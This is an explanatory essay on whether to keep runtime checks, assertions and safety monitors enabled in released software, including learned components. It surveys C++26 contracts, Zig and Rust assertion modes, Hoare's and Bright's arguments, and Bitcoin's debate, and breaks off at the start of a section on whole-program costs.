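# Whether to disable runtime checks and safety monitors on AI components for performance

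## What runtime checks are and what they cost

A runtime check is any test a program makes on itself or its inputs while it runs. A payment program may check that an amount is positive before moving the money, and a flight computer may check that a sensor reading is one the sensor can physically produce. Sutter's *GotW #97 Solution* traces the practice to a 1947 report by Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann and a 1949 paper by Alan Turing.

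Programmers have long argued over whether to leave such checks running after release. A check uses processor time on every run and finds nothing if the program has no faults, but few programs have none, and testing misses some. The question is harder for components trained on data, such as a car's vision system or a language model, because nobody can specify exactly what their correct output is. Checks on these components have to rely on indirect evidence and will sometimes be wrong.

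### Assertions, exception handlers and safety monitors

An assertion is a statement in the code that a condition must hold at that point. In Sutter's example, `assert( min <= max )`, the programmer is sure that the lower bound never exceeds the upper one and has the program test it. If the condition turns out false, the program has a bug, possibly in the assertion itself, since the programmer's belief may have been mistaken. An assertion tests only what the programmer believed when writing the code.

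Things can go wrong even in a program with no bugs, such as when a remote computer fails to answer or a user types nonsense. For these cases, Sutter recommends exceptions or error codes instead of assertions. When an operation cannot complete, it reports an error, and code called an exception handler takes over. The handler relies on the error report, which rarely identifies the cause. For example, the handler receives the same division-by-zero error whether the cause is a user's typing mistake or a bug in a distant part of the program.

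A safety monitor is a separate part of a system that watches another part's inputs, state or outputs and can warn, block or take over. Its designers need to know what acceptable behaviour looks like, but not how the monitored component reaches its answers. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) describes a monitor on a European rocket. An on-board computer received data from one of two identical navigation units and switched to the other if it detected that the active unit had failed. Airliners have similar arrangements. Bright (2008), who used to design airliner flight controls, recalls in *Assertions in Production Code* that other computers double-checked the answers.

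### One conversion, with and without a check

A small operation shows what is at stake. A 64-bit floating-point number can hold fractions and enormous magnitudes, up to about 10 to the power 308. A 16-bit signed integer holds only whole numbers from -32,768 to 32,767. Programs often convert the one into the other, for instance to fit a measured speed into a compact message. The number 1,000.7 becomes 1,000, and the fraction disappears. For 40,000 there is no correct result, because the integer has no room for it. (An unprotected conversion of exactly this type set off the failure that destroyed the first Ariane 5.)

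If a C program converts an out-of-range floating-point number to an integer without a check, the behaviour is undefined, so the compiler, which turns source code into machine instructions, may produce any result. In *The overflow when converting from float to integer is undefined behavior*, Cuoq (2013) converted the same number, 2 to the power 31, twice to a slightly larger integer type of 32 bits. One conversion gave 2,147,483,647 and the other gave -2,147,483,648, which are the opposite ends of the range. The compiler had worked out one result in advance and left the other to an instruction on the Intel processor, which follows a different convention. Two widely used compilers, GCC and Clang, both behaved this way. Testing one of the conversions would therefore not have reliably predicted the result of the other.

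*FLP34-C. Ensure that floating-point conversions are within range of the new type*, a coding rule from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, includes sample code for a runtime check. The code tests for values that are not numbers and for magnitudes outside the permitted range, and converts only the values that pass. For the rest, the sample has only the comment "Handle error", so the programmer has to decide what to do. Halting the program keeps it from outputting a wrong number, but also prevents it from producing the correct numbers that would have followed.

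The program can also saturate, meaning it substitutes the nearest legal value, so that 40,000 becomes 32,767. The Rust language adopted saturation in 2020 for conversions that previously had undefined results. *Announcing Rust 1.45.0* (Rust Release Team, 2020) illustrates the change with a smaller integer type, which holds 0 to 255. Converting 300 to this type used to print 0 on the writer's machine, though only by chance. It now gives 255, while -100 and a value that is not a number both give 0. Rust also added an unchecked conversion for programmers who need the speed, which they must mark as unsafe.

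The table shows these outcomes for the 16-bit case. Its second column assumes that the machine keeps only the lowest 16 bits of the whole number, which is one possible result without a check.

| Number to convert | No check (lowest 16 bits kept) | Check that stops | Nearest legal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000.7 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40,000 | -25,536 | program halts | 32,767 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,960 | program halts | 32,767 |

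The worst case is the bottom row, where a million becomes 16,960 without a check and looks like an ordinary reading. Saturation gives 32,767, which is 967,233 too low and looks the same as a genuine reading of 32,767.

An assertion would catch the 40,000 just before the conversion, if the programmer had written one. A handler would take over just after the conversion, if the conversion reported an error. A monitor on the receiving computer would have only the converted readings to check. It could flag a fault when the speed dropped from 32,000 to -25,536 between two readings. If the program had saturated instead, the readings would hold steady at 32,767, and the monitor might well miss the fault.

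### Three ways to disable a check

A program can fail a check only if someone has first said what it should do. A specification states what a component must do, exactly enough to judge whether a given output is right. A contract is the part that states what the component requires of its callers and what it guarantees in return. Under the conversion's contract, the caller must supply a number whose whole part fits into 16 bits, and the result will be that whole part.

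"Disabling a check" can mean three things. The first is removing the detection, so the test never runs. In C and C++, a single build setting does this to every standard assertion in a program. The second is removing the response, so the test still runs and may log a failure, but the program continues regardless. The third is raising the threshold, so the check responds only to more extreme cases. For example, engineers might set a monitor to fire when consecutive readings jump by 500, then raise the limit to 5,000 after a week of pointless alarms. The conversion has no threshold to raise because the integer type fixes its limits.

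C++26, the forthcoming version of C++, has names for some of these choices. It lets programmers write contracts, which are conditions that should hold, directly into their code. *Make Contracts Reliably Non-Ignorable* (Neațu, Alexandrescu and colleagues, 2026) describes the four settings for handling them. Under "ignore", the program continues without testing the condition. Under "observe", it tests the condition, runs code that can record a violation, and then continues. "Enforce" runs the same code but then normally ends the program, while "quick-enforce" ends it immediately. Switching from "enforce" to "observe" therefore lets the program continue after a violation but still detects it, while switching to "ignore" removes detection too.

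The person who writes a check does not necessarily choose its setting. A build configuration can weaken the check later, and Neațu and colleagues object that for some conditions "non-enforcement constitutes a defect rather than a configuration choice". The objection had some effect. National standards bodies did not approve C++26 at the first ballot, mostly because of disputes over contracts. Sutter reports in *C++26 is done (again)!* (2026) that the C++ committee kept the feature in November 2026 and added a label that lets a programmer mark a particular check as always enforced. A second ballot is still to come.

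A program can still detect an error after the assertion that checks for it is removed. Sutter shows a function that must never receive zero. An assertion tests for zero during development, and directly below it an ordinary test returns an error code if a zero arrives anyway. The release build drops the assertion but keeps the ordinary test, so it still detects a zero but responds more mildly than the assertion would.

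### Three meanings of "performance"

Someone who proposes disabling a check for performance may be concerned about the computation it uses. Engineers usually state this as overhead, a percentage of what the unchecked system needs. The overhead of the range test on a conversion is often tiny, and the Rust Release Team notes that the compiler can often remove the test when it can prove that the number will fit. Rust's developers asked for benchmarks before the language adopted saturation, and the results were mixed. A status note of November 2018 in the GitHub discussion *floating point to integer casts can cause undefined behaviour* described them as good in many projects and "quite negative for some". A program that does little except convert numbers runs the test millions of times, whereas the overhead is too small to measure in a program that converts one number a second.

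Performance can also mean delay, which doesn't always depend on how much computation a check uses. A check that runs alongside the component on a spare processor may use a lot of computation without delaying it, while a check that uses almost none may still make the component wait for a reply from another machine. Whether a delay matters depends on the deadline. If a controller must send a command every 20 milliseconds and its other work takes 10, it has time for a 5-millisecond check. If its other work takes 16, the same check makes every command late.

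Finally, checks can make a system less useful through false alarms, where a check fires although nothing is wrong. Even for the conversion, a programmer might naturally write the assertion as "no greater than 32,767", which would fire on 32,767.5 although that value converts safely because the fraction drops away. This is easy to fix, and Cuoq's analysis tool does so by setting the limits one whole unit further out. A monitor that judges camera images has no such exact limit, and small error rates add up. At ten images a second it makes 36,000 judgements an hour, so if it fires wrongly on one image in 10,000, it raises between three and four false alarms every hour. Passengers will not put up with that for long if each false alarm brakes the car.

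Each way of disabling a check relieves different problems, so the right choice depends on what people are complaining about. Removing the detection relieves all of these problems, but the check is lost. Removing only the response ends the interruptions, and perhaps the delay if nothing has to wait for the verdict, but the processor does the same work as before. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real faults through and saves essentially no computation. It can therefore help a team whose users are tired of false alarms without deleting the test, but it won't help a team that needs processor time back.

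### Components without a specification

A learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, is a part of a system whose behaviour developers fitted to data instead of programming it from a specification. A sorting routine, by contrast, has a specification that a program can check on any list without knowing how the routine works: no item in the output is smaller than the one before it, and the output contains exactly the items in the input. A pedestrian detector takes the pixel values of an image and returns the places where it finds people. To check that output, a program would need to know where the people are, which is what the detector is meant to find out. Developers can count the detector's mistakes on images that people labelled by hand, but images from the road have no labels. A program can still check that every reported position lies inside the image, but a detector that misses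 a child in plain view can pass that check.

### The main views

Some programmers think all checks should stay on after release. Bright defends this view from his experience with airliners, where engineers distrust the software no matter how many people have reviewed it line by line. Others think checks are for testing and should be removed afterwards. Bright lists the arguments they gave in an online debate among C++ programmers, which were that the program runs faster without checks, professional code has no bugs left to find, an abrupt halt loses data and looks bad to the customer, and the data being checked may not matter anyway.

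Others decide check by check. Sutter suggests that part of an operating system might keep its tests for security faults in production and drop those for less serious bugs. Neațu and colleagues point out that many large codebases already do something similar, with one kind of assertion for development builds and another that always stays on. Another view is that whether to keep a check depends on what the system will do when the check fires, so engineers should settle that before they argue about the test's overhead.

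## The case for keeping checks on after release

### Hoare's life-jacket

In *Hints on Programming Language Design*, C. A. R. Hoare (1973) compared programmers who remove checks before release to a sailing enthusiast who wears a life-jacket when training on dry land but "takes it off as soon as he goes to ...". He was criticising programmers who debugged with a "checkout" compiler that added checks, then switched to an ordinary compiler for production. Hoare thought this absurd because nobody relies on the results of a debugging run, whereas a wrong result in production "could be expensive or disastrous". He also warned that the two compilers might give different results, especially for a subtly incorrect program. A fault could then appear only in the version without checks, where the programmer had nothing to help find it.

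In the early 1960s, Hoare led work on a compiler for the language ALGOL 60 at Elliott Brothers, a British computer manufacturer. ALGOL 60 programs keep data in arrays, which are lists whose items are identified by number, or subscript. If a program writes to item 101 of a 100-item array, an unchecked machine may overwrite whatever lies next in memory. Hoare's compiler therefore made programs check every subscript against both ends of the array each time they used it. Hoare recalled in his Turing Award lecture, *The Emperor's Old Clothes* (1980), that the company later asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch these checks off for production runs. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often subscript errors occurred in production. He added that in any respectable branch of engineering, neglecting such elementary precautions "would have long been against the law".

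In *Assertions*, Hoare (2003) retells the story and mentions a "significant performance penalty" from the checks, but he gives no figure and doesn't say how many customers the company asked. These customers wrote their own programs, so they waited for the slower runs and would also have suffered from the wrong results. A company that sells finished software is in a different position because its users suffer much of the harm from a silent error.

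The life-jacket comparison also makes the choice look easier than it is. A life-jacket keeps a sailor afloat with little inconvenience, whereas an assertion can slow a program considerably, and if it simply halts the program, the work stops unless something else takes over. In the 1973 paper, Hoare would tolerate a loss of 10 to 40 percent in the efficiency of compiled programs, but not programs that ran two or ten times slower.

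### Testing the premises

The argument for keeping checks on is that testing never covers every input a program will receive, and errors do the most harm in real use. Once an assertion fails, the code after it runs on a false assumption, so stopping the program early limits the damage and shows where it began.

Testing misses some inputs. Suppose a fault affects one input in a million. Ten thousand random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, yet users who run the program a million times a day will hit it about once a day. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The students tested their own work, and each program then went through an acceptance test of 200 typical inputs. When the researchers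 ran the programs on a million simulated inputs, the individual programs were extremely reliable, but some still failed.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argue that statistical testing cannot establish how reliable software is when lives depend on it. At a rate of one failure per billion hours, a single copy would run for more than 100,000 years, on average, before it failed.

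It is less clear how many faults testing leaves behind. Hoare had expected testing to become less and less effective as programs grew, but in *Retrospective* (Hoare, 2009) he admits that he got this "spectacularly wrong". He had come to think that rigorous testing drives error-prone programmers out of the profession, and that those who remain write nearly correct programs. A check in such a program will rarely find anything. But Hoare also notes that hackers exploit weaknesses that no reasonable testing could remove. Because hackers choose their inputs, a fault that ordinary users would almost never meet can still be dangerous.

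Gaps in testing are a reason to keep checks only if the checks would catch the errors that testing missed. Randy Brukardt (2005), discussing the Ada programming language in *Contract checking in Ada*, says that assertions detect "unanticipated conditions before much damage is done". A programmer has to write each assertion in advance, but needs to anticipate only the condition that should hold, not the ways it could fail. For example, a check that the lower bound does not exceed the upper one detects a violation whether the cause is a typing mistake, a faulty calculation or another part of the program overwriting the numbers. It does not catch errors that leave the two bounds in the right order.

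Errors usually do more harm in real use than in testing, but how much more depends on the program. *This thread on Hacker News terrifies me* (Bright, 2018) started a debate about this among users of D, the programming language Bright created. One user objected that stopping a game at every failed assertion "would be madness". H. S. Teoh replied that he had lost all his progress in games that showed visual glitches, kept running and quietly corrupted the save file. He might have kept his progress if the games had stopped at the first glitch.

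The premise about false beliefs comes closest to being a matter of logic. Graham (2017) argues in *In defence of assertions* that after an assertion fails, the processor "has absolutely no business" going on to the next instruction, because whoever wrote that instruction assumed the assertion would hold. Graham has often heard programmers argue that a list must be in chronological order because the program adds items as they arrive, and has just as often seen such lists out of order. Code that treats the last item as the newest will then use old data, and its output may not look wrong.

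A wrong value can be a symptom of a more serious fault, which is Teoh's answer to the argument that checks can be removed because the data may not matter. If a variable that sets the colour of a title bar holds an impossible number, the colour is unimportant, but something may have corrupted the program's memory, or an attacker may be at work. How seriously to take the symptom depends on the language. Hoare observed that a slight error in machine code can do unlimited damage, because any instruction can change anything. In a language that always checks array subscripts, an out-of-bounds write to an unrelated array cannot change the title bar's colour, so the impossible value is more likely to be a local mistake.

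Early detection helps programmers find bugs. In his first job, Hoare found that errors often overwrote the data he needed to diagnose them, at a time when a lucky programmer got to use the computer once a day. The computer scientist John Regehr says assertions shorten the distance between a bug and its visible effects. But an assertion only has to record the failure to help locate a bug. To limit the damage, the program must also change what it does, and stopping helps only if it does less harm than carrying on.

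### Airliners and independent backups

In *Program logic bugs vs input/environmental errors*, Bright (2014) draws on aircraft design to argue for keeping runtime checks. Engineers at his former employer asked what would happen if each part failed, and if the answer was that the plane would crash, they kept working on the design. Bright argues that runtime checks are essential to this approach because a program that detects a fault can still save the user's work, warn that the results are unreliable, restart from a known good state or hand over to a backup. On an airliner, the faulty system shuts down and its backup takes over. Many systems have one backup, which Bright calls "dual path", and some, such as the hydraulics, have two.

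*Safe Systems from Unreliable Parts* (Bright, 2009) compares two ways to cut a component's failure rate from 10% to 1%. Making the component ten times better might cost ten times as much. Adding a backup that also fails 10% of the time only doubles the cost, and both fail together 1% of the time (10% of 10%).

The multiplication works only if the two components fail independently, as Bright stresses. If the main component fails 10% of the time and the backup fails in half of those cases, the pair fails 5% of the time. If the backup is an exact copy with the same design fault, the pair fails as often as one component alone. The first Ariane 5 lost both of its navigation units this way. Bright's example is a "gamma knife", a machine that treats brain tumours with radiation. Its emergency shutoff did nothing during a software failure, and staff had to run in and pull the patient out. He infers,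 from what he admits is scanty information, that the shutoff relied on the same software as the rest of the machine. He suggests instead holding the radiation shields open with electromagnets and adding a switch that closes them by cutting all power.

Bright (2009), in *Designing Safe Software Systems Part 2*, recommends keeping a backup independent by having separate teams write the two versions without talking to each other. The teams should use different algorithms, programming languages and processors, and a third group should look for accidental similarities. A hardware comparator then shuts the system down if the two results differ. These measures address the obvious ways the versions might share a fault, but Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that they aren't enough. Their students also worked separately, but several programs failed together on substantially more inputs than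 independence would predict. Some inputs are presumably harder to handle correctly, whoever writes the program.

The experiment shows that engineers cannot simply multiply the programs' failure rates, though backups can still help because the programs did not all fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need. Cost used to be another obstacle, because three versions cost about three times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same specification. But when the versions vote on an output, those that share a mistake can still outvote a correct one.

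Most programs have no independent backup. One participant in Bright's 2018 debate pointed out that if the software of a fly-by-wire aircraft stops entirely, the pilot loses control. Bright's design avoids this only because another system can take over. For a program that runs alone, Bright's argument is a weaker reason to halt when a fault appears, but still a good reason to detect the fault and save work or warn the user.

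### Cro's essay and its critics

The debate resumed in May 2026, when *You Must Fix Your Asserts* (Cro, 2026) called disabling assertions in released software an "irredeemably bad practice". Loris Cro works in Zig, a programming language that can treat assertions in two ways. In a checked build, a false assertion halts the program. In an unchecked build, the compiler assumes that every assertion is true and uses this to make the program faster. For example, if an assertion states that a number is never negative, the compiler can leave out the code for handling negative numbers. If the number is negative when the program runs, the program may do anything.

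C and C++ programmers usually delete assertions from release builds. This saves the time the tests would take, but the compiler can't use the asserted conditions to optimize the code. Cro thinks this makes no sense. A team that cannot risk misbehaviour should keep the tests, and a team that will accept the risk for speed should let the compiler assume the conditions hold. A team that deletes the assertions relies on unchecked beliefs and is still "leaving performance on the table".

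This dilemma overlooks one advantage of deletion, which is that removing a wrong assertion leaves correct code working. If the programmer deletes the assertion that wrongly rejects 32,767.5 before a 16-bit conversion, the conversion still works, whereas a correct program may break if the compiler relies on that assertion. Cro replies that a program can go badly wrong without any help from the compiler. In an SQL injection, for example, an attacker types database commands into a form and the program carries them out. That shows that deletion can be dangerous, but not that it is as dangerous as letting the compiler rely on a wrong assertion.

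The commenter kazinator raised a similar objection on the forum Hacker News, where signa11 (2026) posted the essay as *Asserts in Zig*. Programmers write an assertion, kazinator argued, when they are not completely sure that it holds or fear that it may stop holding later. A promise that the compiler may rely on needs more certainty, so it should have a different name, and programmers should choose between the two case by case.

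The best counter-example came from a Zig forum thread that shares the essay's title, *You Must Fix Your Asserts*. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database, disable assertions in release builds, partly because the program runs three times slower with them. But when they cannot prove that a condition always holds, they keep checking it in the release build, which has code to handle a violation, while a test build halts. This comes close to an ideal that Hoare offered in 2003, that teams should omit only assertions they have proved. Cro answered that developers as thorough as SQLite's could hand their disabled assertions to the compiler, but that disabling them remained a bad idea for "generic" software. This made his rule depend on how good the developers are, and few teams are likely to consider themselves careless.

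Cro's other argument applies beyond Zig. Suppose a function asserts that a task has already started. The assertion is occasionally false, but never in testing, and the release build doesn't check it. Later, another programmer trusts the assertion and leaves out a safety step that a started task wouldn't need. The new code also passes its tests, but it may contain a security hole. If the check had stayed on in production, a failure might have exposed the mistake before anyone wrote code that relied on it.

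A commenter in signa11's thread describes how hard it is to reverse the habit of leaving assertions off in production. The commenter's former employer had a large C++ codebase and for many years enabled assertions only in test builds. About three years ago, it planned to enable them in production "soon", after fixing the ones that failed most often. It was still planning to when the commenter left this spring. This is one person's account of one company, but it fits Cro's prediction that the longer a team leaves its assertions off, the more it will fear turning them on.

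### When a crash costs more than the error

People who run software for others have reason to dislike assertions. jmmv (2013) warns that a misplaced one can cause a "massive, possibly distributed outage". If a server handles a thousand customers at once and an assertion fails for one of them, halting the server cuts off the other 999. If the same input reaches every server, they all halt.

Defenders reply that the alternative to an outage may be worse. In *Assert in production*, dtornow asks whether the reader would rather be offline for a few hours or have sensitive data exposed. The essay discusses an outage in which a component crashed on an oversized file. It argues that the fault lay in the system's failure to recover, because engineers must expect components to crash. This is Bright's principle, and it has the same weakness. If recovery means restarting the component and the oversized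 file is still there, the component will crash again.

A viewer would be furious if a video player crashed at the climax of a film, but would prefer a crash to letting an attacker take over the computer. A post on the blogs of Gentoo, a version of the Linux operating system, calls this choice a "false dichotomy", because the player should handle the error and go on showing the film. That is the best outcome where it's possible, but programmers can only write handling code for errors they foresee, and assertions are most useful for errors that nobody foresaw.

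Some programs keep their checks after release but don't always stop when one fails. Knot Resolver, which looks up internet addresses, may be handling many requests when an assertion fails. According to a former developer in the *You Must Fix Your Asserts* thread, it then copies itself and crashes the copy, leaving a snapshot for the programmers to examine, while the original logs the failure and continues as best it can. The program has a second kind of assertion, which always stops it, for errors from which it cannot sensibly recover. Hoare reported in 2003 that many teams at Microsoft left assertions in the code they shipped but had a failure trigger an exception handler, which recovered in a way that was reasonable for the customer.

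A check that halts the program can also let attackers crash it on purpose. TigerBeetle, a financial database, deliberately crashes on some invalid inputs from outside. A participant in the Zig thread asked whether an attacker could use this to take down chosen machines at chosen times. A TigerBeetle developer answered that the design assumes trusted communication between the machines, which operators have to ensure by other means. Where communication isn't trusted, the programmer would do better to reject bad input with an ordinary error.

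### When the assertion is wrong

A mistaken assertion can fail while the program is working correctly. In production, the check then causes the only failure the user sees. Cro argues that the team should find and fix the wrong assertion, which it can't find with the check switched off. Sutter similarly advises in *GotW #97 Solution* that the surer a programmer is of an assertion, the more valuable it is to learn that it was false. Both are right about the value of the discovery, but a check that halts the program disrupts its users.

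A team can often make the same discovery without stopping the program. The day after publishing his essay, Cro added a note accepting that a failed assertion might write a line to a log instead of stopping the program. He thinks this is sensible where crashing is worse than continuing and somebody will read the log and fix the problem. A team could start a new assertion in this mode and let it stop the program only after it has gone some months without a false alarm. During those months, however, the assertion would not stop the program when a real error occurred, so the error could do damage.

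Even firm defenders of runtime checks make exceptions for speed. Brukardt would turn them off in the most performance-critical parts of a program. Cro releases his website generator, which people mostly use for personal blogs, with checks off because he wants it to be fast. For a chat program that will handle personal information, he plans to keep checks on in his own code but leave them off in some of the libraries, including those that process video and sound.

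## The case for removing checks, wholly or selectively

Brukardt and Cro treat removing checks as an exception for where speed matters most, but many programmers do it routinely. Steve McConnell's handbook *Code Complete* gives the conventional advice to compile assertions in during development and out for production. Tratt's *Rust's Two Kinds of 'Assert' Make for Better Code* describes a general fear among programmers that assertions slow programs down, although nobody can know how much they slow a given program without measuring it. Some removal is therefore habit. There are also good reasons to remove checks, but each applies only to some of them.

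### Redundant, slow and oversized checks

A runtime check is redundant if the condition it tests has already been proven. If a loop counts from 0 to 99 and uses the counter as a subscript for a 100-item array, the subscript can never fall outside the array, so testing it on every pass is wasted work. Compilers detect many of these cases and leave out the test. An early proposal for contracts in C++ (Abrahams, Crowl and colleagues, 2005) would have let the compiler skip any assertion it could determine to be true.

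A reader of *GotW #97 Solution* commented that an overheating processor or a compiler bug can break even a proven condition, and would want the checks on before a life-critical operation despite a proof. Most programs have likelier problems than a faulty processor, so for them a proof is a good enough reason to drop a check. But few programmers have a proof. They usually have a strong belief that the condition holds, which is what assertions are meant to test.

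When nobody has proved a check unnecessary, the usual argument for removing it is speed. In *Runtime asserts are not free*, Lemire timed a loop that copies an array word by word, then added an assertion that each value is below a fixed limit. On an M2 processor with the Clang compiler, this simple comparison tripled the running time, from 0.3 to 0.9 nanoseconds per word.

The comparison itself may account for only part of that slowdown. Tratt points out that an assertion adds a branch, where the processor has to take one of two paths, and that it can make the compiler miss an optimisation. A compiler can easily turn a plain copy into instructions that move several words at once, but it probably can't do so when the program might have to halt at any word. *Measuring the cost of non-debug asserts in production code*, a thread on the Rust users' forum, mentions that Rust's error message for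 a failed subscript check includes the bad subscript, so the program must work out that number before it halts, which can block other optimisations.

Assertions can also speed code up. If a program asserts once that a list has at least three items, the compiler can drop the separate bounds checks on the first three. *Measuring the cost of non-debug asserts in production code* includes several replies that make similar points. Tratt suspects that assertions slow code down more often than they speed it up, but admits to having no hard data.

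Some checks take far more computation than the operations they protect. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. In a list of a million items, this takes about 20 comparisons. Confirming first that the list is sorted takes 999,999 comparisons, about 50,000 times as many. A program that did this before every search would lose the benefit of sorting the list.

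LLVM's *Hardening Modes* describes a "fast" mode for libc++, a widely used version of the C++ standard library. The mode is intended for production and includes only security-critical checks that run in constant time, meaning that they take no longer on a long list than on a short one. It can therefore include a test of whether a subscript is in range, which needs only the subscript and the list's length, but not a test of whether a list is sorted, which takes longer as the list grows.

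### Bitcoin's debate about crashing the network

The digital currency Bitcoin keeps its records on thousands of computers, called nodes, that pass messages to one another. Bitcoin developer sipa (2014) argued in *Dealing with assertions and optional consistency checking* that assertions in this software could endanger the whole network. An attacker who found a message that made an assertion fail could crash any node that received it. If nodes passed the message on before crashing, it might "even wipe out the network entirely".

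sipa wanted programmers to write more assertions, as a record of what they assumed, and thought the fear of crashes was holding them back. The proposal was to replace every assertion with a check that users could switch on from the command line. Debug builds would have these checks on by default and release builds would have them off.

Another developer, laanwj, replied with a list of past bug reports in which assertions had caught a problem, usually a corrupted database. Without the assertions, those nodes would have kept running on bad data, perhaps harming their owners or the network. laanwj also asked about array bounds checks. An attacker who can write outside an array may be able to do much more harm than a crash would. sipa answered "Fair enough" and suggested two levels of checks, optional and mandatory, with some optional checks becoming mandatory after a few releases.

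A third developer, jgarzik, wanted as many low-overhead checks as possible to run at all times but thought assertions were a bad way to write them, because a failed assertion ends the program. Programmers also misuse assertions for ordinary problems such as a full disk, which jgarzik said had happened in Bitcoin. If a check had to be off, jgarzik preferred to disable it at runtime rather than leave it out of the build, because rarely compiled code soon stops working. laanwj had seen a related problem in game development, where everyone tested the debug build and faults then appeared in the release build, which nobody had tried.

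Nobody could simply have deleted Bitcoin's assertions, because the software failed to build without them. Some had side effects, meaning they changed something as well as testing it. For example, if an assertion removes an item from a list and tests that the item was there, deleting the assertion leaves the item in the list. Tratt has made this kind of mistake more than once and has heard of an organisation that banned assertions because of it.

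sipa's argument is strong against halting and much weaker against detection. A check that writes to a log can't bring down the network, though the node may then carry on with corrupted data. For the author of a library, the choice is harder still, because the author doesn't know which programs will use it or what a crash would cost them. Lemire reports that some projects refuse any library that ends the program on an error, while some of the people who package software for distribution insist that the assertions stay in.

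### Ignoring an assertion and assuming it

A compiler can ignore a disabled assertion, as in most C and C++ release builds, or assume its condition is true, as in Zig's unchecked builds.

The difference shows up in code that has both an assertion and a fallback, like Sutter's function that must never receive zero. The following lines apply the same pattern to `table`, an array of 100 items numbered 0 to 99.

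```
assert(i < 100);
if (i >= 100) return ERROR;
table[i] = value;
```

Suppose a bug elsewhere in the program sets `i` to 150. If the assertion is on, the program halts at the first line. If the compiler ignores the assertion, the second line catches the bad subscript and returns an error. If the compiler assumes the assertion is true, then `i` is always below 100 and the test on the second line can never succeed, so the compiler deletes that line to save time. The program then writes 51 places past the end of the array, where it may overwrite other data, corrupt a customer's record or give an attacker a way in.

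The programmer wrote the second line in case the assertion was wrong, but the optimisation removed that protection because of the assertion. The damage can also appear far from the assertion, because compilers apply such conclusions to other parts of the program. In Cro's example, a program reaches a case that the programmer had marked as impossible. With the current Zig compiler, it continues as if it were in one of the other cases. A different version of the compiler might produce different misbehaviour.

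In 2005, Abrahams and colleagues counted it as a benefit that the compiler "can always assume contracts to be true" and could use a function's precondition to optimise its body. This is safe if the conditions hold or if the program tests them first. A check that stays on gives the compiler the same information, because the program continues past it only if the condition is true. Assuming the condition without testing it therefore saves only the work of running the test, and it means that any mistaken assertion could cause a fault in otherwise correct code.

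Cro says that video games and other real-time media programs rely heavily on these optimisations, and offers some evidence that the danger is smaller than people think. Ghostty's developers distribute their terminal program for Apple computers as an unchecked build. It has had two fairly serious published security holes, and neither involved corrupted memory. Two holes in one program are limited evidence, but they do show that attackers can exploit a program without corrupting its memory.

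### Two kinds of assertion

Tratt used to see little point in assertions but now writes as many as possible, largely because Rust has two kinds. `debug_assert` normally runs only in debug builds, while `assert` also runs in release builds, and programmers cannot switch it off with a build setting.

Tratt chooses between them mainly by how much he trusts an assumption. Some assumptions are about the outside world, such as that no item in a warehouse has an empty barcode. Others are about the program's own structure, such as that nobody calls a certain function with a number below 2. He expects normal testing to catch mistakes about the program's structure, but he has much less faith that it will catch mistakes about warehouses, because he knows programming but not warehouses. Deleting all the assertions from a release build therefore removes the checks on the assumptions he trusts least, just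 as the program starts receiving real barcodes.

Tratt writes `debug_assert` freely, without thinking about its speed, and keeps `assert` for assumptions that are especially important or doubtful. Each time he writes an `assert`, he considers how much it will slow the program and whether he could become confident enough to downgrade it to `debug_assert`. The weak point of this approach is his confidence in testing. In Cro's example, the false assumption that a task had already started was about the program's own structure, and it passed every test.

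Sutter decides which checks to enable based on how serious the bug would be, and adds in *GotW #97 Solution* that the choice may also depend on where the program runs. A team might enable different checks on a customer's computer, in its own data centre, and on a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to attract attackers.

The Rust forum thread distinguishes three groups of checks. Some are essential because other code relies on them for memory safety. Some are useful in production unless they slow a particular application too much. The rest are clearly too slow to run all the time. One participant noted that Rust has no separate statement for the useful but optional checks, and wanted a way to turn all assertions off, at least for benchmarking. Others replied that a global switch would be dangerous because so much code depends on `assert` for safety. They recommended using a profiler to find where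 the program spends its time, then looking only at the one or two assertions in busy loops that affect performance.

### What C++26 settled on

C++26 lets programmers state in a function's declaration that it requires a positive number (`pre`), for example, or returns one (`post`). They can also put a condition inside the function with `contract_assert`. The build determines whether the program ignores, observes, enforces or quick-enforces these conditions. None of the four settings lets the compiler assume that an untested condition holds, so a fallback like the one in the array example survives when a build ignores the contracts.

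The label that the committee added in November 2026 gives C++ something close to Rust's two kinds of assertion. After a line that makes the short name available, a programmer can write `contract_assert<enforced>(x > 0)` to get a check that no build setting can weaken. According to *C++26 is done (again)!*, the program will not continue past that check if the condition is false. Conditions without the label still follow the build setting. Rust's ordinary `assert` always runs, whereas a C++ programmer has to request that guarantee with the label.

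The label met what several national standards bodies had called their main request, but other critics wanted contracts removed from the standard altogether. Falco, Voutilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Returning C++26 for the Evaluation It Skipped*, urged the national bodies to vote against the draft. Most of their case concerns procedure. They argue that the committee counted votes without recording how it had answered the objections. They also complain that nobody has enough experience of contracts in real use, and quote Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++, calling the design "novel, unique, untried, untested, and unimplemented". Sutter (2026), in *C++26 is done!*, had reported in March that the GCC compiler's developers had already added contracts to their unreleased version. That answers the charge that nobody had implemented contracts, but gives little evidence of how they work in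 large programs.

After the first ballot failed, the committee voted 111 to 9, with 8 abstentions, to send out the amended standard with contracts still in it. Dargo (2026), in *Trip report*, found that people at a C++ conference were optimistic about the second ballot, though the committee's convener told them C++26 had come close to being cancelled. The details could still change until that ballot passes.

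### What checks cost in whole programs

The first use of contracts in C++26 is a "hardened" standard library. Dargo explains in *C++26* (2026) that this library standardises checks that the main C++ libraries already offered in different forms. Developers have much more experience with these checks than with contracts in general, and most of the published figures come from Google.

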